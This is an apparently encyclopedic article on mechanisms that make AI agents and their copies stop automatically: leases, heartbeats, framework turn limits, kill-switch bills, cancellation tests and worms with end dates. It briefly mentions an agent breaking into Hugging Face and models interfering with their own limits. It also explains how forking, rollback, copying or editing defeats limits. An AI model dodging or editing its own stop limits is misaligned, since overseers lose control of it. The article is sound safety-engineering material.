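# Mechanisms that make deployed AI systems and their copies lapse automatically

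## What it means for an AI system to lapse

An AI system lapses when it stops working, or loses the power to act, because a time limit expired or a renewal did not arrive. Nobody has to send a stop command. Many ordinary computing systems work this way. A website's security certificate expires on a fixed date, and an online banking session closes after some minutes of inactivity. Engineers have built and tested such mechanisms for decades, but most designs for AI are recent proposals. Much of the interest in them is due to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools for hours or days with little supervision. An agent can keep running after its owner no longer needs it, or in a copy that the owner has forgotten or never knew about.

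With on-demand shutdown, a system runs until a person or program sends a stop command to it or to the machine that hosts it. Somebody must first notice a problem, decide to act, find every running copy and get the command to a machine that will carry it out. If any of these steps fails, the system keeps running. Under a lapse mechanism, the system stops unless somebody keeps granting it permission to run. A cut network cable that blocks a stop command would therefore leave the first system running, but would eventually stop the second because renewals could not reach it.

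### The kill-switch bills of 2026

American legislators have so far concentrated on on-demand shutdown, which they call a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes kill switches as systems that let an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event in progress. The paper compares them to safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process once they identify hazardous conditions. Such a system may not need a person to trigger it, but it does need a sign of danger. A lapse stops even a well-behaved system if its renewal fails to arrive.

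The most detailed bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House. It covers companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or programming interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce output), cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", such as sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

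Under the sponsors' text of the bill, dated 13 July 2026, no model or permission ends on a set date, and no company has to renew anything to keep its system running. An emergency order would require the company to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That is sensible if investigators want to examine the system afterwards, but it also leaves the system ready to be restarted. The bill's only default outcome is that a company's petition for the Secretary to reconsider an order counts as refused if the company receives no decision within five days.

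A company could still use a lapse mechanism to comply. If each running copy of its model needed a new permission every ten minutes, the company could carry out an order by issuing no more permissions, and every copy would stop within about ten minutes. The bill neither requires nor forbids this design, and it doesn't specify how many minutes a company has to carry out an order.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and that Lieu wanted the House to pass it in the lame-duck session, before a new Congress sits. The Hugging Face breach began, as the article notes, in an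 internal evaluation with an unreleased model, but the bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing, and its definition of a covered company assumes that the company offers a system to third parties. A government can order a system to stop only after an official classifies the event as one that permits the order. An expiring permission runs out during a test as it does anywhere else, though it helps only if it runs out before the damage occurs.

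The Senate bill is John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on 15 September that senators expected neither this bill nor two others on AI to move. The next day Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance it, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, which was enough to block the request. Kennedy said in the debate that the bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and that the developer, not the government, would be responsible for using it (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). This is again shutdown on demand, and his account mentions no end date or renewal. Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September (ITPro,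 *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts on 18 September to consider a kill switch among other measures.

Critics of these plans say AI software is too widely spread to shut down easily. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that it sits on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) adds that large systems run across many data centres, with backup equipment meant to keep workloads running through an outage. Lapse has an advantage here because a copy that depends on renewal stops without it, even if nobody knows where the copy is.

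Lapse does less well against the worry about disruption. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions, and Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned ITPro that workflows could break overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Someone who uses a kill switch at least decides that the danger justifies the disruption, whereas a failed renewal server can cause the same disruption without anyone deciding to. Lapse also doesn't settle who shuts a system down and when that is justified, which Frazier (2026) considers dangerously unclear in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* Whoever controls renewal can stop the system by doing nothing, so a rule about who may stop it has to cover who may decline to renew it.

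### The four parts of a lapse mechanism

Any lapse mechanism needs a limit that runs down. This is usually time, but it can also be steps (a step might be one call to the model), operations of a particular kind, or money. A time limit runs down even while an agent sits idle, but an agent that goes idle after 20 of its 500 allowed steps can still use the other 480 next year. However, a time limit needs a clock that neither the system nor its operator can turn back.

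Some mechanisms can be renewed, while others simply run out. A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless its issuer renews it. The issuer may want evidence before renewing, often a heartbeat, which is a message sent at regular intervals to prove that its sender is still running and still authorised. In some recent designs, a sub-agent (an agent started by another agent) keeps its access only while its parent's heartbeats arrive. The renewer can be a person, a server or another agent. If the agent renews its own lease and no one else can refuse, it can extend its run indefinitely, and the mechanism takes effect only if the agent crashes.

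The enforcement point is the component that checks whether a permission is still valid and refuses the request if it is not. It could be a line of code in the agent's own software, a cloud provider's login service, or a circuit on a chip. Very often it checks a credential, which is data such as a token or certificate that a program presents to prove who it is or what it may do. An issuer can also revoke a credential, which means cancelling it before its stated expiry. Revocation is closer to on-demand shutdown than to lapse, because the enforcement point has to be notified of it, whereas it can detect expiry by comparing a date with its clock.

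The designer must also decide what happens when the enforcement point cannot tell whether the permission is valid, perhaps because it has lost contact with the issuer. It can refuse to let the system continue, which is called failing closed, or let it continue, which is called failing open. An operator who runs a hospital's software on the system will be tempted to fail open, for reasons much like Paul's. But if the mechanism fails open, anyone who wants the system to continue can easily keep it running by blocking the connection.

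These four choices determine the exposure window, the longest time a system can keep acting after its authorisation should have ended. Take a lease of length T, and suppose that the owner decides to end the agent's authority just after a renewal. The agent can begin new actions for almost the whole of T. If the clocks of the issuer and the enforcement point disagree by up to e, and an action that passed the check can run on for up to d, then

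exposure window ≤ T + e + d.

A shorter lease shrinks the window but makes the system less reliable. If a thousand agents hold one-hour leases and each requests renewal when half the lease remains, the issuer handles 2,000 renewals an hour. If its server fails, it has about thirty minutes to recover before any agent stops by mistake. Two-minute leases make the largest term in the window thirty times smaller, but the issuer must then handle 60,000 renewals an hour, and agents start to stop after a one-minute outage.

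### What a copy of an agent contains

The main parts of an agent are the model's weights, the agent framework, memory, credentials and compute, and copying affects them differently. The agent framework is the ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and keeps its memory. Memory is the conversation, notes, files and counters from the task so far. Compute is the processors and electricity that run all of this.

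| Part | What copying preserves | What happens to a limit kept there |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every number, and so every ability and trained habit | A trained habit of stopping goes along, but further training can weaken or remove it |
| Agent framework | All the code, including any step or time check | The check goes along, and whoever runs the copy can edit it |
| Memory | The state at the moment of copying | The copy gets its own counter, at the old value |
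| Credentials | The data, if the agent can read them | The end date goes along, and a digital signature prevents changes to it |
| Compute | Nothing; the copy needs a machine of its own | The limit stays with the original machine or its owner |

Forking an agent creates a second running copy of it, with the same code, memory and possibly credentials. Suppose an agent has used 60 of its 100 permitted steps and keeps the count in its memory. After a fork, each copy has 40 steps left, so together they can take 80. An absolute end date works better because both copies reach it at the same moment, provided that both use a trustworthy clock. Rollback restores an earlier saved state, which can include an old clock reading, counter or permission. If the operator saves the agent's state at step 10 and restores it at step 99, the agent has 90 steps left again, and the operator can repeat this indefinitely.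 The usual defence is a monotonic counter, which can only increase, stored where the restoration does not affect it. The enforcement point can then recognise an old state because its recorded number is lower than the counter's.

The general argument for keeping the limit outside is short:

1. A limit inside the copied part is data or code on a machine.
2. Whoever controls the machine that runs the copy can change the data and code on it.
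3. So whoever controls that machine can change or delete the limit.

Premise 2 has two exceptions. The common one is a signed credential. Anyone can copy it, but changing its end date breaks the signature, and the enforcement point will then reject it. The limit travels with the copy, but the copier can't extend it. This works because the check happens elsewhere, at a service that trusts only the issuer's signature. The other exception is special hardware. Some chips can hold a key that they will not export, and some support remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software it is running. A distant enforcement point can require this statement before renewal, and so refuse a copy whose operator has deleted the step check.

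An outside check stops only what passes through it. If someone copies an agent's unencrypted weights and framework to their own computer, the copy loses access to the company's mailbox, database and cloud account when the credentials expire, but the model still runs. It can still write code or plan, and it can act wherever its new operator supplies fresh credentials. The definition of lapse therefore has to include losing the power to act as well as ceasing to work, and a claim that an agent "expires" is incomplete without specifying which of its powers expire. A copy that starts on new hardware also needs a source of compute, which is why experiments on self-replicating agents consider rented machines and money.

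The same boundary appears in the House bill. A company that hosts a model controls the machines running it and can stop them, but it has no such control over machines on which others run weights it has published for download. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu accepts that the bill as written would not affect such open-weight models. An expiry date inside the published file would not help much, because the user could remove it.

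### Watchdogs, packets and leases

The oldest similar mechanism in computing is the watchdog timer, a hardware counter that runs down unless a program resets it regularly. If the program hangs, the resets stop, the counter reaches zero and the circuit restarts the machine. As in a lapse, the action happens because an expected signal is missing. But the program resets its own timer, which proves only that it is running, so an agent that had escaped its owner's control would still pass the test.

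Internet packets carry a different kind of limit. The Internet Protocol standard of 1981 gives each packet a number, at most 255, called its time to live (the newer version of the protocol calls it the hop limit). Every router that forwards the packet lowers the number by at least one, and a router that brings it to zero discards the packet. Without this rule, a packet caught in a loop between misconfigured routers could circulate indefinitely. The number is stored in the packet, so copies keep it, but enforcement happens outside the packet and works because nearly all routers follow the rule. The rule limits how far each packet goes but does not prevent packets from multiplying. If every router forwarded two copies of each packet it received, a packet with ten hops left could turn into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before the limit ended them.

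Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced the lease in *Leases*, a 1989 paper on distributed file systems. In these systems, a computer may keep a local copy of a file from a central server. The server must not allow changes to the file while that computer still relies on its old copy, so it requests the computer's approval before each change. But a crashed computer can't respond, and the server could wait forever. Gray and Cheriton had the server grant the right to rely on the copy for a fixed term only. If the computer doesn't respond, the server waits for the term to end and then makes the change. Short terms of about ten seconds performed well in their model and in the system they evaluated.

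The guarantee rests on two assumptions that need separate justification for AI systems. The first is that the clocks roughly agree, since a holder with a slow clock will keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. The second is that the holder is honest. Gray and Cheriton designed for machines that crash or lose contact, not dishonest ones, and their scheme relies on the holder to stop trusting its own copy when the term ends. If an agent or its operator might ignore the end of the lease, the lease has to be checked at the resource the agent is trying to use.

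In *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, a 2024 article in *The Atlantic*, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed standard ways for AI agents to wind down, with limits on their actions, time or impact. He worried about agents that people start and then forget, which he compared to dead satellites left in orbit. Actions and time are easy to count, but impact is much harder to measure because an agent that sends one email may do more harm than one that sends a thousand. An enforcement point would need a unit of impact before it could refuse anything on that basis. A standard would also have to settle who may renew an agent's limits, and whether the agent's own software or the services it calls should check them.

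## Time and step limits in agent frameworks

Such a limit is easiest to put in the agent's own software, because an agent already runs in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. The model does the planning, and the agent framework handles the rest. To enforce a turn limit, the framework checks a counter before each call to the model and makes no further calls once the counter reaches the limit, so the limit does not depend on the model following an instruction to stop.

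Developers also limit running time, tokens (the pieces of text providers charge for) and spending. These limits are less exact if the code checks them only between calls. If an agent has spent $4.90 of a $5 budget, it passes the check, and if the next call costs 40 cents, it stops at $5.30. Long tool calls can cause proportionally larger overruns of a time limit. If the agent starts a two-hour data export one minute before its limit, a check between turns will end the loop an hour and 59 minutes late.

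### GitHub's stop-after setting

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents on a software project, on a schedule or in response to events such as a new bug report. According to GitHub's *gh aw*, the system can use several companies' agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The "stop-after" setting disables a workflow's triggers after a deadline, and GitHub suggests this setting for trials, experiments and schedules with a limited budget.

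A developer writes a workflow as a text file containing a block of settings and the agent's instructions. In the settings, the line `stop-after: "+25h"` sets a deadline 25 hours away. A fixed date also works, but the shortest unit is an hour. The developer then runs a compile command, which converts the text file into a lock file that GitHub's servers can execute. GitHub's *Ephemerals* specifies that the 25 hours count from this compilation. The compiler stores the resulting date and time in the lock file.

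Whenever something triggers the workflow, a preliminary job checks the deadline before any AI starts (GitHub's *Compilation Process* calls this job "pre_activation"). If the deadline has passed, the agent does not start. A run already under way continues, so other limits determine how long it can last. By default, the agent has 20 minutes, according to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, and other jobs in the workflow, including those that publish the agent's output, have 360 minutes each. An agent that starts one minute before the deadline can therefore work for 19 minutes after it, and its output can appear even later. This is the term d in the formula for the exposure window.

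GitHub has changed the rule for resetting the deadline, or at least its description of the rule. In May 2026, GitHub's *Triggers* said that recompiling a workflow reset its stop time. By October, *Ephemerals* said that recompiling leaves the stored time alone unless the user adds the option `--refresh-stop-time`. In May GitHub also described the hours as counting from the trigger, which would make little sense for a scheduled workflow, since every new trigger would restart the count.

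The difference matters because authors recompile often. Any change to a workflow's settings requires it, according to GitHub's FAQ. Under the May rule, a workflow with a seven-day limit would never lapse if its author changed a setting every six days. Under the October rule, someone has to request the extension. Authors can change the agent's instructions without recompiling, so they can still give it a completely different job under the old deadline.

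Copying a workflow to another project gives it a new deadline or none. GitHub's *CLI Commands* lists the options `--stop-after` and `--no-stop-after` for the installation command. Their names suggest that the person installing the workflow can replace the original limit or remove it. Even if they keep a limit of "+25h", the count should restart when they compile their copy.

GitHub also lets authors put an expiry date on the issues (entries in a project's task list) that an agent creates, but a separate maintenance workflow has to find and close the expired issues. It runs every two hours if the shortest expiry is a day or less, and once a day if it is five days or more. If a project turns maintenance off, the issues stay open indefinitely. Stop-after doesn't depend on a clean-up job, because its check runs after the trigger and before the agent starts.

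### Tools that finish after the stop

Ending a loop is easier than ending a tool that is already running. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests what six open-source frameworks do with work in progress when a run times out, when its owner cancels it and when it pauses for a person's approval. It does not test turn or budget limits, but a framework that enforces such a limit in the middle of a turn must also deal with work in progress.

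For each stop setting, Khan, an independent researcher, wrote the smallest program that could show a failure, and defined failure before running it. The tests used no language model, because stop settings are part of the framework's code. Instead of taking an outside action, such as sending an email, the programs added a line to a log, which showed whether the action would have happened before or after the stop.

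| Framework | Timeout during a tool call | Cancellation during a tool call | Action parallel to an approval pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action happens after the reported timeout | Asynchronous tool stops; tool on a worker thread still acts | Goes ahead |
| LangGraph.js | Action happens after the reported timeout | Tool still acts | Goes ahead |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | No late action | Tool on a worker thread still acts | Goes ahead |
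| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action happens after the reported timeout | Asynchronous tool stops; tool on a worker thread still acts | Goes ahead |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Asynchronous tool stops; framework refuses to put a timeout on a synchronous tool | Asynchronous tool stops; tool on a worker thread still acts | Goes ahead |
| CrewAI | Caller waits past the deadline, and the action happens | Tool still acts | Not applicable: review comes only after the action |

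The versions of LangGraph and the Microsoft framework that Khan tested had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. The actions that occurred after that deadline are partly a warning to developers who add their own timeouts. OpenAI's solution is the most cautious because a developer who asks for a timeout that the framework cannot enforce gets an error before anything runs.

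Whether cancellation stops a tool depends on how the tool runs. An asynchronous tool hands control back whenever it waits, such as for a reply from a website, and Python can deliver the cancellation at that point. A blocking tool runs on a separate worker thread, and the framework can only stop waiting for it. The caller then sees a cancelled run, but the thread keeps running and can still, for example, send an email. In JavaScript, even an asynchronous tool can keep running after cancellation, because the language cannot interrupt a promise, the object that represents a result still to come.

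Khan also ran the tests on Temporal, an engine that records each step of a program so that the program can resume after a crash. When a tool running on a worker thread sent heartbeats, it received the cancellation through them and stopped before acting. Without heartbeats, the same tool acted after the caller had seen the cancellation. Heartbeats can therefore deliver a stop signal to a tool as well as show that it is still running, but the tool has to be written to use them.

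Approval pauses failed to stop parallel actions in all five frameworks that have them. When one of two parallel branches paused for approval, the action in the other branch went ahead, and a later rejection could not undo it. In Khan's test of 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as the pause went ahead, but none of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, nor any of the 363 that depended on the approval. LangGraph can hold back the next step, but it does not cancel actions already started in the current one. A turn counter has the same weakness. If the model requests five tool calls in its last permitted turn, all five can run.

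With real models choosing the actions in LangGraph, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. Khan had picked three tasks that tend to trigger the fault, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. In 71 opportunities on customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, GPT-4o and Claude never combined an action that needed approval with a harmless lookup in the same turn. Acting one step at a time protected the user there, but whether the models do so depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it launched both in the same turn in all 500 runs.

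### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that must admit every outside action before a tool performs it. Each request includes the run's identity and a key for the action. SoundGate refuses the request if the owner has cancelled the run, if it has already admitted the same action, or if a person has rejected it. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a person decides. Otherwise it admits the action. A worker thread that survives a cancellation can still finish its computation, but SoundGate refuses its request to send the email.

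In the 1,200 runs with real models, no action escaped when SoundGate was in place. Khan also ran 20 τ-bench episodes with immediate approval, and SoundGate admitted all 20 legitimate database changes, with a median overhead of 1.1 milliseconds each. Both tests are the designer's own, and the second is small, but they show that the gate did not prevent escapes by refusing everything.

If a tool cannot reach SoundGate, the tool cannot act. SoundGate can also write its decisions to disk before confirming them, so a crash does not erase the list of cancelled runs. Khan added a watchdog that rejects a held action if nobody decides on it within a set time, which was half a second in the test. If the watchdog fails, the action stays on hold.

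All of this depends on every tool going through the gate, and a developer who forgets to connect one leaves a way around it. Khan's stronger version uses the Linux kernel to block network connections to anywhere except SoundGate, so a forgotten tool produces an error. Even then, the gate controls actions but not computation, so a cancelled agent can keep calling its model and running up a bill unless the developer routes those calls through the gate too.

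### Orphaned sub-agents

A sub-agent usually has its own loop and counter, and sometimes runs on another machine. If someone terminates its supervisor, the sub-agent keeps running unless the framework links the two. An orphaned sub-agent spends money and takes actions although nobody is waiting for its results. This is an ordinary software fault and requires no intention on the model's part. Operating systems have long had an equivalent, such as a Unix process that outlives the process that started it.

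Khan collected 13 incidents of related faults that users reported on the public issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Most involved approvals and repeated actions. In one, a LangGraph workflow nested inside another did not stop on cancellation. In another, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out, although Khan's own timeout test of that framework found no late action. Some users also complained that cancellation did not reach the deepest active agent. The collection cannot show how common the fault is, because users don't report orphans they don't notice.

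A stop signal should pass down the tree in a fixed order. The supervisor first stops creating sub-agents, since one created during the shutdown could miss the signal. It then signals its existing sub-agents, each of which does the same with its own, and waits for them to confirm they have ended. If a sub-agent does not confirm in time, the supervisor terminates it, along with everything below it. The supervisor ends last, because an operator who kills it first may destroy the only list of what is still running.

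A supervisor that crashes sends no signal, so each sub-agent also needs a limit that works without one. The simplest is an inherited deadline. If the supervisor has 12 minutes left when it creates a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets at most 12 minutes, even if its usual limit is 30. If the supervisor then crashes, the sub-agent still stops by the supervisor's deadline. Shorter leases, or access that depends on the supervisor's heartbeats, can stop it sooner.

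Turns and money need a different rule, because giving each sub-agent a new allowance multiplies the total. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more, making 13 agents including the original. If each had its own limit of 100 turns, together they could take 1,300. A supervisor can prevent this by giving sub-agents part of its own allowance. If it has 60 turns left and gives a sub-agent 20, it keeps 40. The whole tree stays within the original 100 turns, and the agents don't need a shared counter.

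GitHub's default instead limits branching. A workflow can assign work to only one further agent and start only one further workflow, unless its author raises these limits. GitHub describes the effect as linear instead of exponential growth. By contrast, a packet's hop limit bounds the length of a chain but not the number of branches. Under GitHub's default, a chain in which every workflow starts one successor can still go on indefinitely. The parent's deadline may not stop the chain, because stop-after and the 20-minute limit are set separately for each workflow.

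### Trusted hosts and copies

A limit of 50 turns guarantees that one loop calls the model at most 50 times, as long as only the owner controls the machine and the framework's settings. The last tool and any sub-agents may still be running after the loop ends. For the guarantee to hold, the agent must also be unable to edit the limit, because models have interfered with their own limits in some experiments. GitHub's agents have read-only access to the project by default, and separate jobs make any changes the author has allowed, so an agent cannot ordinarily rewrite its own deadline.

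These limits do not bind a copy started by another framework, which calls the model from its own loop and does not check the first framework's counter. Someone with no technical skill can copy the agent's instructions out of an expired GitHub workflow, paste them into Claude Code on a laptop and run the same task with the same model. The old deadline stays in the lock file on GitHub and blocks only the original workflow.

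## Computer worms with built-in end dates

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a user's help. A few worms have an end date in their code, so every copy carries the limit, whereas a GitHub deadline stays behind in the old project. Each copy checks the date against the clock of the machine it has infected, without using an outside server. Liam O Murchu of the security company Symantec said in an interview quoted by SecurityWeek that planned shutdowns are very unusual in malicious software. The exceptions are still the best historical record of what happens when self-copying programs are supposed to expire.

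### Code Red and the wrong clocks

Code Red spread in July 2001 through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and its behaviour depended on the day of the month. From the 1st to the 19th, each copy looked for other servers to infect. On the 20th it stopped spreading and began flooding the White House website with traffic, and after the 27th or 28th (analysts differ) it went dormant.

The first version of Code Red spread slowly because of a programming error. A corrected version appeared on 19 July, the last day of that month's spreading period. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, detected more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours by monitoring probes sent to addresses where no computer existed. Most of these machines stopped probing in the last hour before midnight UTC, as the code required. By then, the limit could prevent few new infections. The number of copies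 had levelled off a few hours earlier because the worm had already found most of the servers it could infect, according to Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*.

Some infected servers had wrong clocks. A server whose clock read 5 July on 25 July would keep looking for victims. On 26 July CERT/CC (2001), a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that because of such machines the worm would start spreading again on 1 August, when correct clocks would again show a date on which it could spread. It did, and by the end of that day Moore and colleagues had observed about 275,000 addresses spreading it. Staniford and colleagues attribute the return to the wrong clocks, but F-Secure's *Worm:W32/CodeRed.F* mentions that someone could also have restarted the worm by hand.

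Very few surviving copies would have been enough to start the August outbreak. Staniford and colleagues estimate that in its first hours each infected server compromised about 0.7 others an hour, compared with 1.8 in July. At the August rate, the number of copies doubles about once an hour, which matches what F-Secure saw that afternoon. After 18 doublings, one copy becomes 262,144.

The pause gave server owners 11 days to install Microsoft's patch, but many did not install it in that time. Each day Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 randomly chosen machines from the July outbreak. The share with the patch rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm had returned. Staniford and colleagues inferred from the worm's slower growth that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems by 1 August, but the direct test by Moore and colleagues seems to be better evidence. Code Red then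 came back every month. It grew stronger each time, for reasons Staniford and colleagues could not explain.

### A two-byte change to Code Red II

Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as the original Code Red, appeared on 4 August 2001. It had a single end date, 1 October 2001, when it was to restart the infected machine and stop spreading. (F-Secure also gives the end of 2002 in one place, but Moore and colleagues and Staniford and colleagues both give October 2001.) Staniford and colleagues report that it died out on that date as designed, while the original kept returning. However, Code Red II had also installed a back door through which anyone could run commands on the server, and this stayed open after the worm stopped spreading.

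In March 2003, 17 months after Code Red II's end date, F-Secure found a variant called CodeRed.F in circulation. It differed from Code Red II by two bytes, and the change let it spread indefinitely in practice. Fisher's *Code Red II Variant on the Prowl* quotes a researcher named Thompson, who put the new end date about 30,000 years away. Thompson had seen only 20 infections by then, and F-Secure did not expect a large outbreak because few vulnerable machines were left, mostly forgotten web servers and home computers without a firewall.

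### Welchia's removal in January 2004

Welchia, also known as Nachi, began to spread on 18 August 2003. It deleted another worm, Blaster, and tried to install the Microsoft patch for the flaw that Blaster exploited, but its own traffic overloaded many networks. Its code contained a message, never displayed, that it would remove itself in 2004.

Welchia read the year from the infected computer's clock, apparently when the program started. Hutcheson (2004), in *Nachia Decline; Increased Activity on Port 1026*, therefore expected it to disappear gradually as people restarted their computers in the new year. A computer that nobody restarted could keep running the worm past its end date. F-Secure recommended using the date check to remove the worm early, by setting the clock to 1 January 2004 and restarting.

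The worm seems to have disappeared on schedule. Lewinski (2004), a network operator, wrote in *Nachi* on 16 January that the worm had made up about half of all incoming traffic flows on his network before its end date, and that this type of traffic had since returned to its earlier level. Four days later, Van Dussen (2004) estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that owners had cleaned only 20–30% of infected machines and that the worm had removed itself from the rest. *Strategies of Computer Worms* (2005) also shows a sudden drop when the removal routine took effect, based on counts from a honeypot (a machine set up to attract attacks) that Frederic Perriot ran from August 2003 to February 2004.

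None of these is a count of the whole internet, and Van Dussen's percentage is one operator's estimate. By comparison, Blaster, which had no end date, was still infecting new machines more than a year after its release. A general clean-up probably doesn't explain Welchia's decline, because Blaster's activity hardly changed in January 2004, even though Microsoft released a Blaster removal tool on 6 January.

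A later variant, Welchia.B, removes itself if the computer's clock shows a date in June, according to F-Secure. It also deletes another worm, Mydoom.A. On 12 February 2004, the day Mydoom.A was due to stop spreading, Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) reported Welchia.B's arrival. Welchia.B could still delete Mydoom.A after that date because a worm that stops spreading remains on the machines it has already infected.

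### Stuxnet and dates set by others

Stuxnet, a worm aimed at selected Iranian organisations, has different end dates for its various ways of spreading. When it starts, it checks the infected machine's date, and after 24 June 2012 it no longer copies itself to USB sticks, O Murchu explains in Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012). The rest of the code still runs. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* locates the date in Stuxnet's configuration data and reports that another way of spreading had already ended on 1 June 2011, while the check on a third allows dates up to January 2030. Securelist suggests that the attackers probably planned to update the worm by June 2011 and to retire or replace it by June 2012.

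An older version, Stuxnet 0.5, stopped spreading on 4 July 2009. Symantec still detected a small number of dormant infections years later, which is consistent with the date ending copying without deleting anything. The effect of the 2012 date is hard to judge because security companies had been detecting and removing Stuxnet for two years by then, and a low count afterwards could be due to their work.

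Duqu, a related spying program, was set to run for 30 days rather than until a fixed date, SecurityWeek reports. If each installation starts its own count, the limit restarts with every copy, as it does when someone copies a GitHub workflow. The operators of Flame, another program found in Iran, shut it down on demand by sending a removal command soon after it was discovered.

The email worm Sobig.F also had a built-in end date. It appeared in August 2003 and stopped mailing itself on 10 September. Police added an end date to Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to distribute other malware. They took over its control servers in January 2021 and sent the infected computers an update that would remove Emotet on 25 April. The update could reach only copies that still contacted those servers, so removal depended on a working update channel as well as on each computer's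 clock.

### Regrowth from copies without a limit

Even if an end date stops 99.9% of a worm's copies, the remaining 0.1% can go on copying. *Strategies of Computer Worms* reports that many worms never stop because the code meant to end them contains errors, and that other people often alter worms to give them "endless" life.

Suppose that N copies exist when the date arrives, that a fraction u of them has no working limit, and that these double every d days. After t days their number is

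uN × 2^(t/d).

The population regains its old size when this equals N, so

t = d × log₂(1/u).

If the limit fails in 0.1% of copies and the surviving copies double every three days, regrowth takes about 30 days. At Code Red's August rate of one doubling an hour, it would take about ten hours. Making the limit more reliable adds little time, because regrowth time depends on the logarithm of the failure rate. With a three-day doubling time, cutting failures from one copy in a thousand to one in a million lengthens regrowth only from 30 days to 60.

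Before the date, copies with and without a working limit spread equally fast, so u stays the same. Afterwards, only copies without a working limit can spread, and they pass the defect on. By the time the population has recovered, nearly every active copy lacks a working limit, so the same date check would not stop it again. Copying thus selects for copies without a limit, even if nobody intends this and the program has no goal of surviving.

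The formula assumes unlimited hosts and no clean-up. If the original worm had filled every available host, growth slows as free hosts become scarce. Under the equation Staniford and colleagues fitted to Code Red, the copies without a limit would reach half the old population after about 30 days and 90% after about 39. They may never reach those levels if the stopped copies still occupy their hosts and block new infections, or if owners have since patched the flaw, as happened with CodeRed.F.

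Clean-up lengthens the doubling time. A population that doubles every three days grows at a continuous rate of about 23% a day. If owners remove copies at a rate of 10% a day, the net rate is 13%, and regrowth takes about 53 days instead of 30. If they remove more than 23% a day, the population shrinks. An imperfect end date can therefore still help, because it leaves owners fewer copies to find. This requires owners to keep looking during the quiet period, and many owners of computers infected with Code Red did not.

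The formula also treats u as a continuous fraction, which makes little sense when uN is close to one. If each of 359,000 copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of lacking the limit, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one such copy existed. In the other 70% of cases nothing would grow back, so a very reliable limit can permanently end a small population.

A worm can keep spreading widely after a fixed end date only if new copies inherit the defect that defeats the date. Copies inherit an edit to the code but not a wrong clock, because each copy reads its own host's clock. Suppose one machine in a thousand has a clock stuck before the end date. A worm on such a machine can still infect others, but the new copies stay active only if their hosts' clocks are also wrong. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, at most about 360 could have active copies. Code Red was not limited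 in this way because its spreading period restarted every month, so copies on machines with correct clocks could spread again too.

A built-in date therefore works best when the author wants the program to end, the date does not recur, and hardly anyone alters a copy before the program runs out of hosts or owners remove it. Welchia came close to meeting these conditions, since its author chose the date and it had only four and a half months to spread before then. A built-in date does not stop someone who wants the program to continue and can edit it. Changing two bytes was enough for Code Red II, and an AI system able to replicate might make such a change to its own copies without human help.

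## Web certificates and access tokens that expire

Every copy of a web certificate also carries its end date, but the issuer's signature prevents anyone from changing that date the way someone changed the date in Code Red II. The certificate is a signed file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. Nearly every website has one, which makes certificates the largest system of automatic expiry in use.

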